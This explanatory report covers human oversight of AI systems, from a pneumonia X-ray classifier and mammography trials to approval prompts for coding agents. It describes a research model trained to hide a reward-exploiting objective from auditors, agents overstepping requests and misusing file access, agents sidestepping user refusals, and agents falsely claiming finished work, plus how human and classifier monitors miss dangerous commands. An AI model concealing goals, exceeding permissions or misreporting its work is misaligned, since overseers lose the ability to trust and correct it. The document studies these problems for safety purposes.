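1. **Check the corrections.** Have a second radiologist review a sample without seeing the first one's choices. Include some correct predictions with good explanations, to learn how often readers "correct" things that were right. Resolve conflicts before training.
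2. **Change the confounder directly.** Add the mark to unmarked images and remove it from marked ones, for healthy and ill patients alike. The scores should hardly move. Include a comparison patch, as in the radiologist's query. This is a better test than looking at new heat maps.
3. **Compare both versions on fresh cases.** Use images that played no part in the corrections or the training. List the errors that the new version fixes and the ones it introduces, because the overall accuracy hides both.
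4. **Look at each group separately.** Compare false alarms and missed pneumonias by scanner, site, age and anything else that might matter. Small groups may need extra images.
5. **Include images without the confounder.** Ideally, some should come from another hospital whose scanner adds no mark. If none are available, edited images are a useful substitute, as in the sugar beet experiment.
6. **Run the new version in the background first.** Let it score current patients without showing the results to anyone, and investigate the cases where it disagrees with the old version.
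7. **Keep the old version ready.** Record which corrections went into the update, so that the developer can remove a bad one and retrain.
8. **Test the readers again.** Tell them what changed and which faults remain, then measure their error detection and false override rates with the new version. The old heat map at least gave an attentive radiologist a visible warning about the mark. If the update removes that warning but leaves some of the classifier's reliance on it, she may catch fewer of the remaining errors than before.

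## Dividing oversight among several people

Checking an update already takes several people, and none of them can see every kind of fault. The hospital therefore has to decide what to show each person, what each person may stop, and how findings reach someone who can act on them.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer covers everything involved in doing the job: the classifier, the radiologist who reads with it, and the rules and deadlines she works under. The oversight layer covers the people, tools and procedures that watch over the job and reduce its risks. It usually needs at least three parts:

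- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. A radiologist does this when she corrects an AI-written report.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases over days or weeks. It can lead to changes in the model, the staff's training or the way the department works.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand retraining.

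In every layer, people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in several. The radiologist is in the task layer when she uses the score to write a report, and in the real-time oversight layer when she overrides the score.

Gaube and colleagues filled in this framework for software that reads head CT scans. A version for the X-ray classifier might look like this:

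| Reader | Layer | What they need to see | What they could miss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Task and real-time | The image, earlier images, the patient's history, the score, the heat map and a list of known faults | A pattern spread across her colleagues' patients |
| Senior radiologist | Systemic | A random sample of finished cases, including those where the radiologist and the classifier agreed | Rare errors outside the sample |
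| Safety officer | Systemic | False alarms, missed pneumonias and overrides, by scanner and software version | Why a particular image went wrong |
| Developer | Systemic | The images behind each cluster of errors, with confirmed diagnoses and scanner settings | How the errors affected patients |
| Compliance officer | Compliance | Audits, incident reports and the uses for which the classifier has approval | Faults that nobody reported |

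Only the radiologist needs a heat map for every patient. The safety officer needs separate figures for each scanner, because an average across scanners can hide a fault in one of them.

The framework is unclear about how often compliance officers should check. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but their radiology example uses periodic audits and reviews after serious incidents. The approach in the example is more practical for a hospital, where a compliance officer who read every report would only repeat the radiologist's work.

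### Passing a finding on

An overseer who finds a risk she can't remove can flag it to another layer of oversight. In the head CT example, the radiologist changes one patient's report, while the clinical lead can suspend the software for the affected type of case and tell the vendor about the fault.

Suppose each of ten radiologists sees two heat maps a week that centre on the scanner mark. A radiologist may not think two odd heat maps are worth reporting, but 20 from the same scanner form a pattern. A button beside the heat map could send the image, score and software version to the safety officer, so the radiologist only has to add what looked wrong and what she did about it. The officer can then group the reports by scanner and send the images to the developer. If the developer confirms that the mark affects the score, the radiologists need to know at once, because they will keep using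 the faulty version until an update is ready.

Flagging a problem achieves little if nobody has to respond. In the hiring system that Gaube and colleagues documented, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem concerns fairness. Either can stop the system, but the instructions leave this to their discretion, so each could wait for the other. The air traffic control example lists a similar risk, that controllers and their supervisors may be unsure who is responsible for what.

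The hospital could avoid this by naming one person for each kind of finding and saying when that person must act. For example, the safety officer might have to investigate within two working days if there are three flags from one scanner in a week. If she does not respond, the software would alert the clinical lead. Whoever is held responsible for a fault should also have the power to switch the classifier off. Otherwise, as Gaube and colleagues warn, an overseer can become a scapegoat for failures that the designers or the organisation caused.

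### What a second reviewer adds

The hospital could also have a second radiologist review every result and let either radiologist block it. Suppose each catches 40% of the classifier's errors, as the radiologist did in the earlier test without the heat map. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of errors, so together they catch 64%.

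If they tend to miss the same errors, the calculation becomes

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is each reader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.36 + 0.12 = 48% of errors, so they catch 52%. With ρ = 1, they miss exactly the same errors and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Two reviewers also block more correct outputs than one. If each blocks 5% of correct outputs and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

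In the earlier set of 1,000 X-rays, 100 of the classifier's outputs were wrong. A second reviewer whose misses were independent of the first reviewer's would catch 24 more of these errors and block about 43 more correct outputs, raising sensitivity (d') from 1.39 to 1.65. If the two reviewers' misses correlated at 0.5, the second would catch only 12 more errors and still block about 43 more correct outputs, so sensitivity would fall slightly, from 1.39 to 1.35. The second reading would then make the hospital more likely to reject outputs but no better at telling wrong ones from correct ones.

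### Why two readers miss the same error

Two radiologists who check a classifier separately can still miss the same errors because they see the same explanation, such as a heat map. Suppose the heat map looks odd for half of the classifier's errors and ordinary for the other half. Each radiologist catches 70% of the errors with an odd heat map and 10% of those with an ordinary one, or 40% overall. Together they catch 91% and 19%, or 55% overall. Their misses correlate at about 0.38, although neither has influenced the other. Adding a third radiologist with the same heat map would raise the total to 62%, compared with 78% if all three missed errors independently.

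The hospital can measure this by having two radiologists read the same test images:

ρ = (share of errors both miss − m₁m₂) / √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two readers' miss rates. If the correlation is high, the second reader needs different evidence. She could read the image and the patient's history without the score or heat map, which might help her catch errors that the heat map makes seem reasonable. Some correlation would remain, because some pneumonias are hard for anyone to see.

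The first reader's verdict can also influence the second reader, so in a blind review the second reader records her answer before she learns that verdict. But each reader still knows that someone else is checking, and may take less care as a result. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to flag, and as likely to follow automated instructions that other information contradicted. The experiment is old and did not involve modern AI.

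If the two readers disagree, the hospital can have a third person arbitrate. The table compares several arrangements for the same 1,000 X-rays. The figures are rounded averages, calculated as if mistakes were independent except where noted.

| Arrangement | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs rejected, of 900 | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| Two readers, either can reject | 64 | 88 | 876 |
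| The same, with misses correlated at 0.5 | 52 | 88 | 864 |
| Two readers, both must reject | 16 | 2 | 914 |
| Arbitration by an equally good reader | 35 | 7 | 929 |
| Arbitration by a better reader | 54 | 11 | 944 |

An arbitrator who is only as good as the first two readers improves accuracy but catches fewer errors than one reader would alone, because at least two of the three people must now reject an output and each usually misses errors. The better arbitrator in the last row rejects 80% of the wrong outputs she sees and 10% of the correct ones, perhaps because she has more time, earlier scans or the result of a later test. She would review about 134 cases, but she would never see the 36 errors that both readers accepted.

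### Two readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides real-world evidence on dividing oversight. In many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that a consensus conference or arbitration may follow.

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how one radiologist read examinations that the software scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

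The final results, from 105,915 women, appeared in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
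| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result just met that standard, with an upper limit below 1.20. It does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the difference between 82 and 93 cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases".

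The evidence that screening found a larger share of cancers with AI is stronger (p = 0.031). The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the extra cancers might therefore not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment, and two years of follow-up is too short to show which.

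Lund University reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% in the trial. If that figure covers only first and second readings, about one examination in eight had two readers. The trial therefore supports giving some cases more attention than others. But it changed the number of readers and gave them both scores and marks, so it cannot show what the marks contributed. It also did not report how often the radiologists caught the software's errors.

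The X-ray hospital could not safely copy this rule, because its classifier gives low scores to some pneumonia patients whose images have no scanner mark, and those patients would get only one reader. The hospital would have to send a random sample of low-scoring images to a second reader as well.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This design makes it harder for the AI's mistakes to influence people before they judge. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI did not reduce cancer detection (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). The review warns against averaging this result with MASAI's, because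 the trials addressed different questions.

### Auditors with different access

In breast screening, later diagnoses reveal many missed cancers. A fault in a language model may never be discovered unless an auditor looks for it, and what she can find may depend on her access.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested this with a model they had given a hidden aim. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers taught their model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit them. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

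Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its training data and its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used tools to look for recognisable concepts inside the model.

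With only four teams, the result is suggestive at best. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, which may have made the search easier than finding a flaw nobody had planted. Even so, the experiment illustrates a problem for anyone who hires an outside auditor. A fifth team that could only send messages might have failed as the fourth did, whereas an auditor with the training data could look somewhere new.

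The hospital has the same choice with its vendor. A safety officer who receives only monthly accuracy figures cannot find the scanner mark, however carefully she reads them. The contract should require the vendor to give her error rates for each scanner and to let an independent auditor test the classifier on edited images.

### What overseers choose to check

An overseer with the right access still has to decide how to spend her time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, October 2025) reports on workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students' work. Each group of three had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

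Most of them began by regrading everything themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. They then considered checking only some answers. Some wanted to check those with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to make more mistakes. Others preferred to check the answers of students who had narrowly failed, or those that were easiest or most fun to check.

These choices would reveal different errors. Checking answers with full marks finds undeserved points, while checking narrow fails finds students whom the AI graded too harshly. If overseers choose freely, several may check the same kind of answer and leave another unchecked. One participant also felt bad about taking points away, which could make a person slower to correct generous mistakes than harsh ones. A coordinator could assign each person a different group of answers and add a random sample from the rest.

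Participants also wanted the interface to make their role clear. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that people would not feel they had to regrade each one. This saves time, but a grade then stands unless someone objects, and the interface would need to record which answers nobody opened. Another participant felt safer because she could share responsibility for the result. Sharing responsibility may make the work more pleasant, but it could also make her less careful. The workshops collected opinions and paper designs, and did not measure how many of the AI's errors people found.

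Faas and colleagues followed this with the three-month study of eight tutors, published in October 2026. In week 9, the researchers added five features to the interface and used the tutors' earlier feedback to change the assistant's instructions. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page where they could share conversations with each other. However, seven of the eight then rated the task as sociable as before or less so.

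Both of these features could weaken oversight if the lecturer relied on them alone. The filter let tutors choose the most interesting conversations, so their findings would not show how often the assistant went wrong overall. At the required minimum of five conversations a week, tutors would have covered at most about a fifth of the 2,493 interactions over twelve weeks, which makes a random sample more important. Sharing a conversation before everyone has judged it would prevent a blind review. The software could keep the discussion closed until two tutors had recorded their answers.

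The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves. One objected to a behaviour in one chat and to its opposite in another. The tutors asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can show such disagreements but cannot determine what the assistant ought to do. Someone with the authority to set the standard has to do so and take responsibility for it. Until then, two reviewers may disagree because they want different things, and the detection rates in the two-reviewer calculation have no clear meaning.

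### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
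- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The hospital's reporting route from radiologist to safety officer to vendor would help it do this in time.

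Article 14 does not require three layers, and it requires more than one overseer only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

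Because both people must confirm the match, either can block it. With the rates from the earlier example, the two would stop 64% of false matches if they missed them independently, and 52% if their misses correlated at 0.5. The law requires separate checks but does not specify whether the second person may see the system's similarity score or the first person's verdict. An organisation that wants the full benefit of a second person should hide the score and the verdict until that person has compared the faces.

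The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, including medical devices such as the X-ray classifier.

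### When required oversight makes a faulty system acceptable

Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight requirements at all. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the promise of human oversight gives governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

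Suppose, for example, that an agency's staff make the wrong decision in 8% of cases. The agency would normally reject an algorithm that is wrong in 10% of cases, but it buys one because a reviewer will check every output. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors, which leaves 6% of all cases wrong. She also overrides 5% of the correct outputs, which makes another 4.5% wrong. The agency now gets 10.5% of its decisions wrong, up from 8%, and can say that a human approved each one.

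One reply is that the reviewer still catches errors that would otherwise harm someone. This is a good reason to keep the reviewer if the agency will use the algorithm anyway, but not a reason to buy the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's criticism and judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by whether an organisation has appointed someone to do it.

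Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would be able to review and approve the decision. The MASAI trial supplied this kind of evidence by comparing a complete arrangement of people and software with existing practice. Few organisations can run a trial with 100,000 people, but a hospital can run the smaller tests described in earlier sections and decide beforehand which result would make it reject the system.

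In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 preprint about policing, Relins and Birks argue that an organisation can have the promised savings from general-purpose AI, meaning language models that people can direct to almost any task, only as far as it relaxes oversight. They accept that a person can oversee a tool with one narrow task. An officer who receives a risk score, for example, can add facts the tool lacks and decide whether the score makes sense. But if a language model summarises a case file or assesses the evidence, it does the officer's own analysis for her. To find a mistake, she has to know the right analysis already or work it out herself, so the tool saves her little.

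They therefore recommend choosing narrow tools where possible and pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers can show how it behaves in specific police tasks. They also want an independent body to oversee this. They would count a tool as general-purpose if a language model performs any step in it, however narrow the finished product looks.

Their argument is too strong for errors that are easier to find than to avoid. If the summary links each claim to a passage in a witness statement, an officer can find an invented quotation without rereading the file. The maze experiments showed that people check an explanation when checking is much quicker than doing the task.

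The argument is much stronger for omissions, which readers also found hardest to spot in the experiment by Park and colleagues. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to write a summary, including 45 to read the file. She might check every linked claim in a model's summary in 10 minutes, but to find out whether the model left out an alibi, she would have to read the file herself. With a full check, using the model could save her at most 15 minutes.

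Dividing the work can help with part of this problem. Officers could check the links in every summary, while a separate team rewrites a random sample of them from the original files without seeing the AI's version. If the team redoes 60 of 1,200 summaries and finds no serious omissions, the true rate of serious omissions is probably below 5%. But up to 57 of the other 1,140 summaries could still have serious omissions that nobody has identified.

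Whether sampling is acceptable depends on who uses the summaries. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone needs protection. A police force that relies on sampling would have to record where each summary goes and require an officer to read the whole file before anyone makes such a decision.

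## Explaining an AI agent's actions to the person who approves them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Someone who runs one on her own laptop usually has no second reader or safety officer. She set the task and wants it finished, but she is also supposed to stop any harmful step.

The radiologist judged one finished output and could compare it with an image, but an agent's user has to judge actions before they happen, often while she is busy with something else. The effects of those actions may never appear in the finished work. For example, an agent can write a correct program but delete an unrelated folder along the way.

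### One permission request

Suppose a researcher downloads a colleague's data analysis project and tells an agent to get it working. The agent proposes to run `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code that file contains. The approval prompt shows the command, the agent's description of it ("Install the packages this project needs") and three choices: allow once, allow and don't ask again, or refuse.

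Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, use this command as an example of an uninformative prompt. It looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. To decide well, the researcher would need to know much more than the prompt shows:

| | What the prompt shows | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | The command | Which files the script reads, creates, changes or deletes, and whether it sends anything over the internet |
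| Scope | Nothing | Whether it stays inside the project folder or reaches her other files and settings |
| Reversibility | Nothing | Whether she could restore what it changes |
| Fit with the task | The agent's description | Whether it does anything that the project does not need |

If she allows it, the script runs with her access to the computer, so it can open almost anything she can. If she also chooses "don't ask again" and the software saves only the text of the command, her approval will cover next month's run too, even if someone has changed the script by then.

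Refusing can be just as unclear. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer describes refusing several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The researcher could then say whether she objects to this script or to installing anything at all.

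An agent can also do more than the user wanted while staying within its permissions. Another developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. A prompt that showed only whether the agent had permission would not have revealed that these changes went beyond the request.

### Approval in 290 reports of misuse

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative.

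Those two figures add up to 111, more than the 105 reports, so the categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. If every report belongs to at least one category, six belong to both, 74 involve only automatic approval and 25 involve only an uninformative prompt. Better wording could not have helped directly in the 74, because there was no prompt to read, but clearer, rarer prompts might have persuaded those users to leave them switched on.

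The reports also support asking about scope and reversibility. Among the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 42% involved harm outside the project and 40% involved data or work that the user could not fully recover. In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on its description of what a command did. But public reports mostly concern failures, so they can't show how often approval fails or prevents harm.

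### How developers read the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Two 2026 surveys suggest that many developers recognise this problem in themselves.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

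Of them, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That makes sense for ordinary project files, which reading cannot damage. But if a script reads a password and sends it to someone else, restoring a backup won't undo the leak. A prompt should therefore present reading a secret as irreversible.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

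Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but it cannot be explained from the survey data.

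Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. Quick approval can also be sensible, for example when an agent runs the same harmless test for the tenth time.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of what people notice. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

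The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as risky, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding the testers to auto mode would have achieved little, because they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to catch the commands auto mode missed as the ones it caught.

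Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic gives no false override rate for the testers or auto mode in this test. Without one, readers cannot calculate sensitivity (d') or tell how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked to reach 89%.

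Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence for that, because a careful reviewer would also approve almost everything if almost every request were safe. The planted commands are better evidence because everyone should have rejected them.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often, according to a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced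 users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have replaced a gate with a switch. If the agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user can stop it after five minutes and discard the changes. She may notice more by watching the work develop than by approving 30 commands separately. But if a script deletes a folder that has no backup, it may finish before she can react. A switch is therefore worse than a gate for actions that take effect quickly and cannot be undone.

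In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65% had interrupted an AI agent because it misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they asked. Only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So even if experienced users interrupt more often, that does not establish that they prevent more harm. They may also take on harder tasks, or differ from the people who stopped using the agent after a few sessions.

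A fair comparison would give both groups the same tasks with the same planted errors, and count how many errors each group stopped before they took effect. The users who interrupt would also need something useful to watch. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and treats real-time monitoring, steering and auditing afterwards as separate practices. It also argues that effective oversight requires knowing the system's abilities and limits and being able to observe it well enough. A user who switches off the prompts and then works in another window can do little real-time monitoring.

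### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. As the agent does more of the work, its user gets less practice at the task, intervenes less often and loses track of what the agent is doing. She is then less able to recognise a rare, serious failure or take over when one occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

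Studies of earlier automation found that operators lose skill and awareness when they stop doing a task themselves. Studies of AI use report less critical thinking and more overreliance. In research on coding agents, experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

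This makes their argument plausible, especially for beginners, who may never learn the task well enough to judge an agent's work. But writing an essay is very different from checking an agent's commands, and a developer who takes shortcuts may still have the skill to do better. Following agents' overseers for a year and regularly testing them on the same kinds of error would give stronger evidence. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session, so tiredness or habit explains it better than lost skill does. If tiredness is the cause, a break might be enough, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

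Mitchell and colleagues also conjecture that a feedback loop could form. Tired users approve plans without reading them properly. If a developer trains the next model on those approvals as signs of success, the model may learn to write confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, and users would then check even less. A developer could look for this by having experts check a random sample of approved plans from each version of the model. If approvals rose while the share of sound plans stayed level or fell, the approvals would be a poor training signal.

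The paper answers three alternative views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but it only shows that adapting will be harder. Part of their evidence that people are struggling now consists of self-reports.
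- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read a better explanation, and that no interface can change a workload that leaves too little time for review. This fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 42% sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.
- **Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. If developers train models on approvals from inattentive users, the training could also reward the wrong behaviour.

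Anthropic's results suggest a fourth possibility, that software should check individual commands while people concentrate on plans and results. This would reduce approval fatigue but give people even less practice at judging commands. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether overseers still catch them. Anthropic's experiment shows a safe way to do this, since only the text of the prompt was dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

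### Comparing the designs

A designer can show fewer prompts, make each one more informative, or move the review to another point in the task. Researchers have tested some of these changes much more thoroughly than others.

| Design | What has been tested | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts, chosen by consequence | User-written rules and an automated check, both with people | How the automated check performs in independent tests with a false override rate |
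| Preview of effects | A filesystem that holds changes for review, tested with agents | Whether people who see the effects make better decisions |
| Plan review | Questions about a plan, tested with people | Whether reviewing the plan prevents harmful actions later |
| Summary after the run | No test of whether readers find errors | Whether people notice one bad action in a long list |
| Referral to a second person | No test on agents' actions | How many more harmful actions the second person stops |

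In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested permission rules that users set themselves. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group had to approve each action, and another had a model review them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

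The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Setting up the rules also took time, so the total time spent was not reliably lower.

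Fewer prompts therefore don't guarantee better decisions. One possible reason is that people trusted a request more because they thought it had already passed their rules, but Yan compared whole designs and so could not isolate the cause. The test also had only 18 actions, so the group that approved each one may not have reached the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts.

Wu and colleagues suggest previewing which files an action will touch and what it will change. In their survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, and Wu and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether previews improve decisions.

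A preview must also be accurate, and for a script the only reliable way to learn its effects may be to run it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that lets a command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. For `python3 setup.py`, the researcher might see this:

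- 40 new files in the project folder
- one change to her computer's startup settings
- one blocked attempt to read her login key.

She doesn't need to understand the script to see that the last two have nothing to do with analysing data. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the usual 99% success rate with fewer interactions. But a user still has to notice the bad changes, and a filesystem can't take back an email or a payment.

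**Plan review.** Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They seem to engage more with plans, although many may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. In the earlier experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, asking people to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance. But someone reviewing a plan to "install the required packages" would not learn what setup.py does, and the agent may depart from the plan. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task over confirming only at the end, but this preference does not show which errors people catch.

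A summary produced after the agent's run can't prevent an irreversible action, but it can help the user find damage while a backup still exists. The software should compile it from a log of the agent's actions, because an agent that writes its own summary may omit the problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record of this kind. The summary should list irreversible actions first, then actions outside the project folder, so that a user who stops reading after five lines has seen the most important ones.

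Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a review for consequential actions and separating the overseer from anyone who benefits if the action goes ahead. A colleague who is not waiting for the analysis has less reason than the user to rush. But the colleague can catch a problem that the user missed only with the list of effects or the script itself, and enough time to read it. Few organisations could do this for every command, so it makes most sense for actions such as payments, deleting data without a backup or publishing private information.
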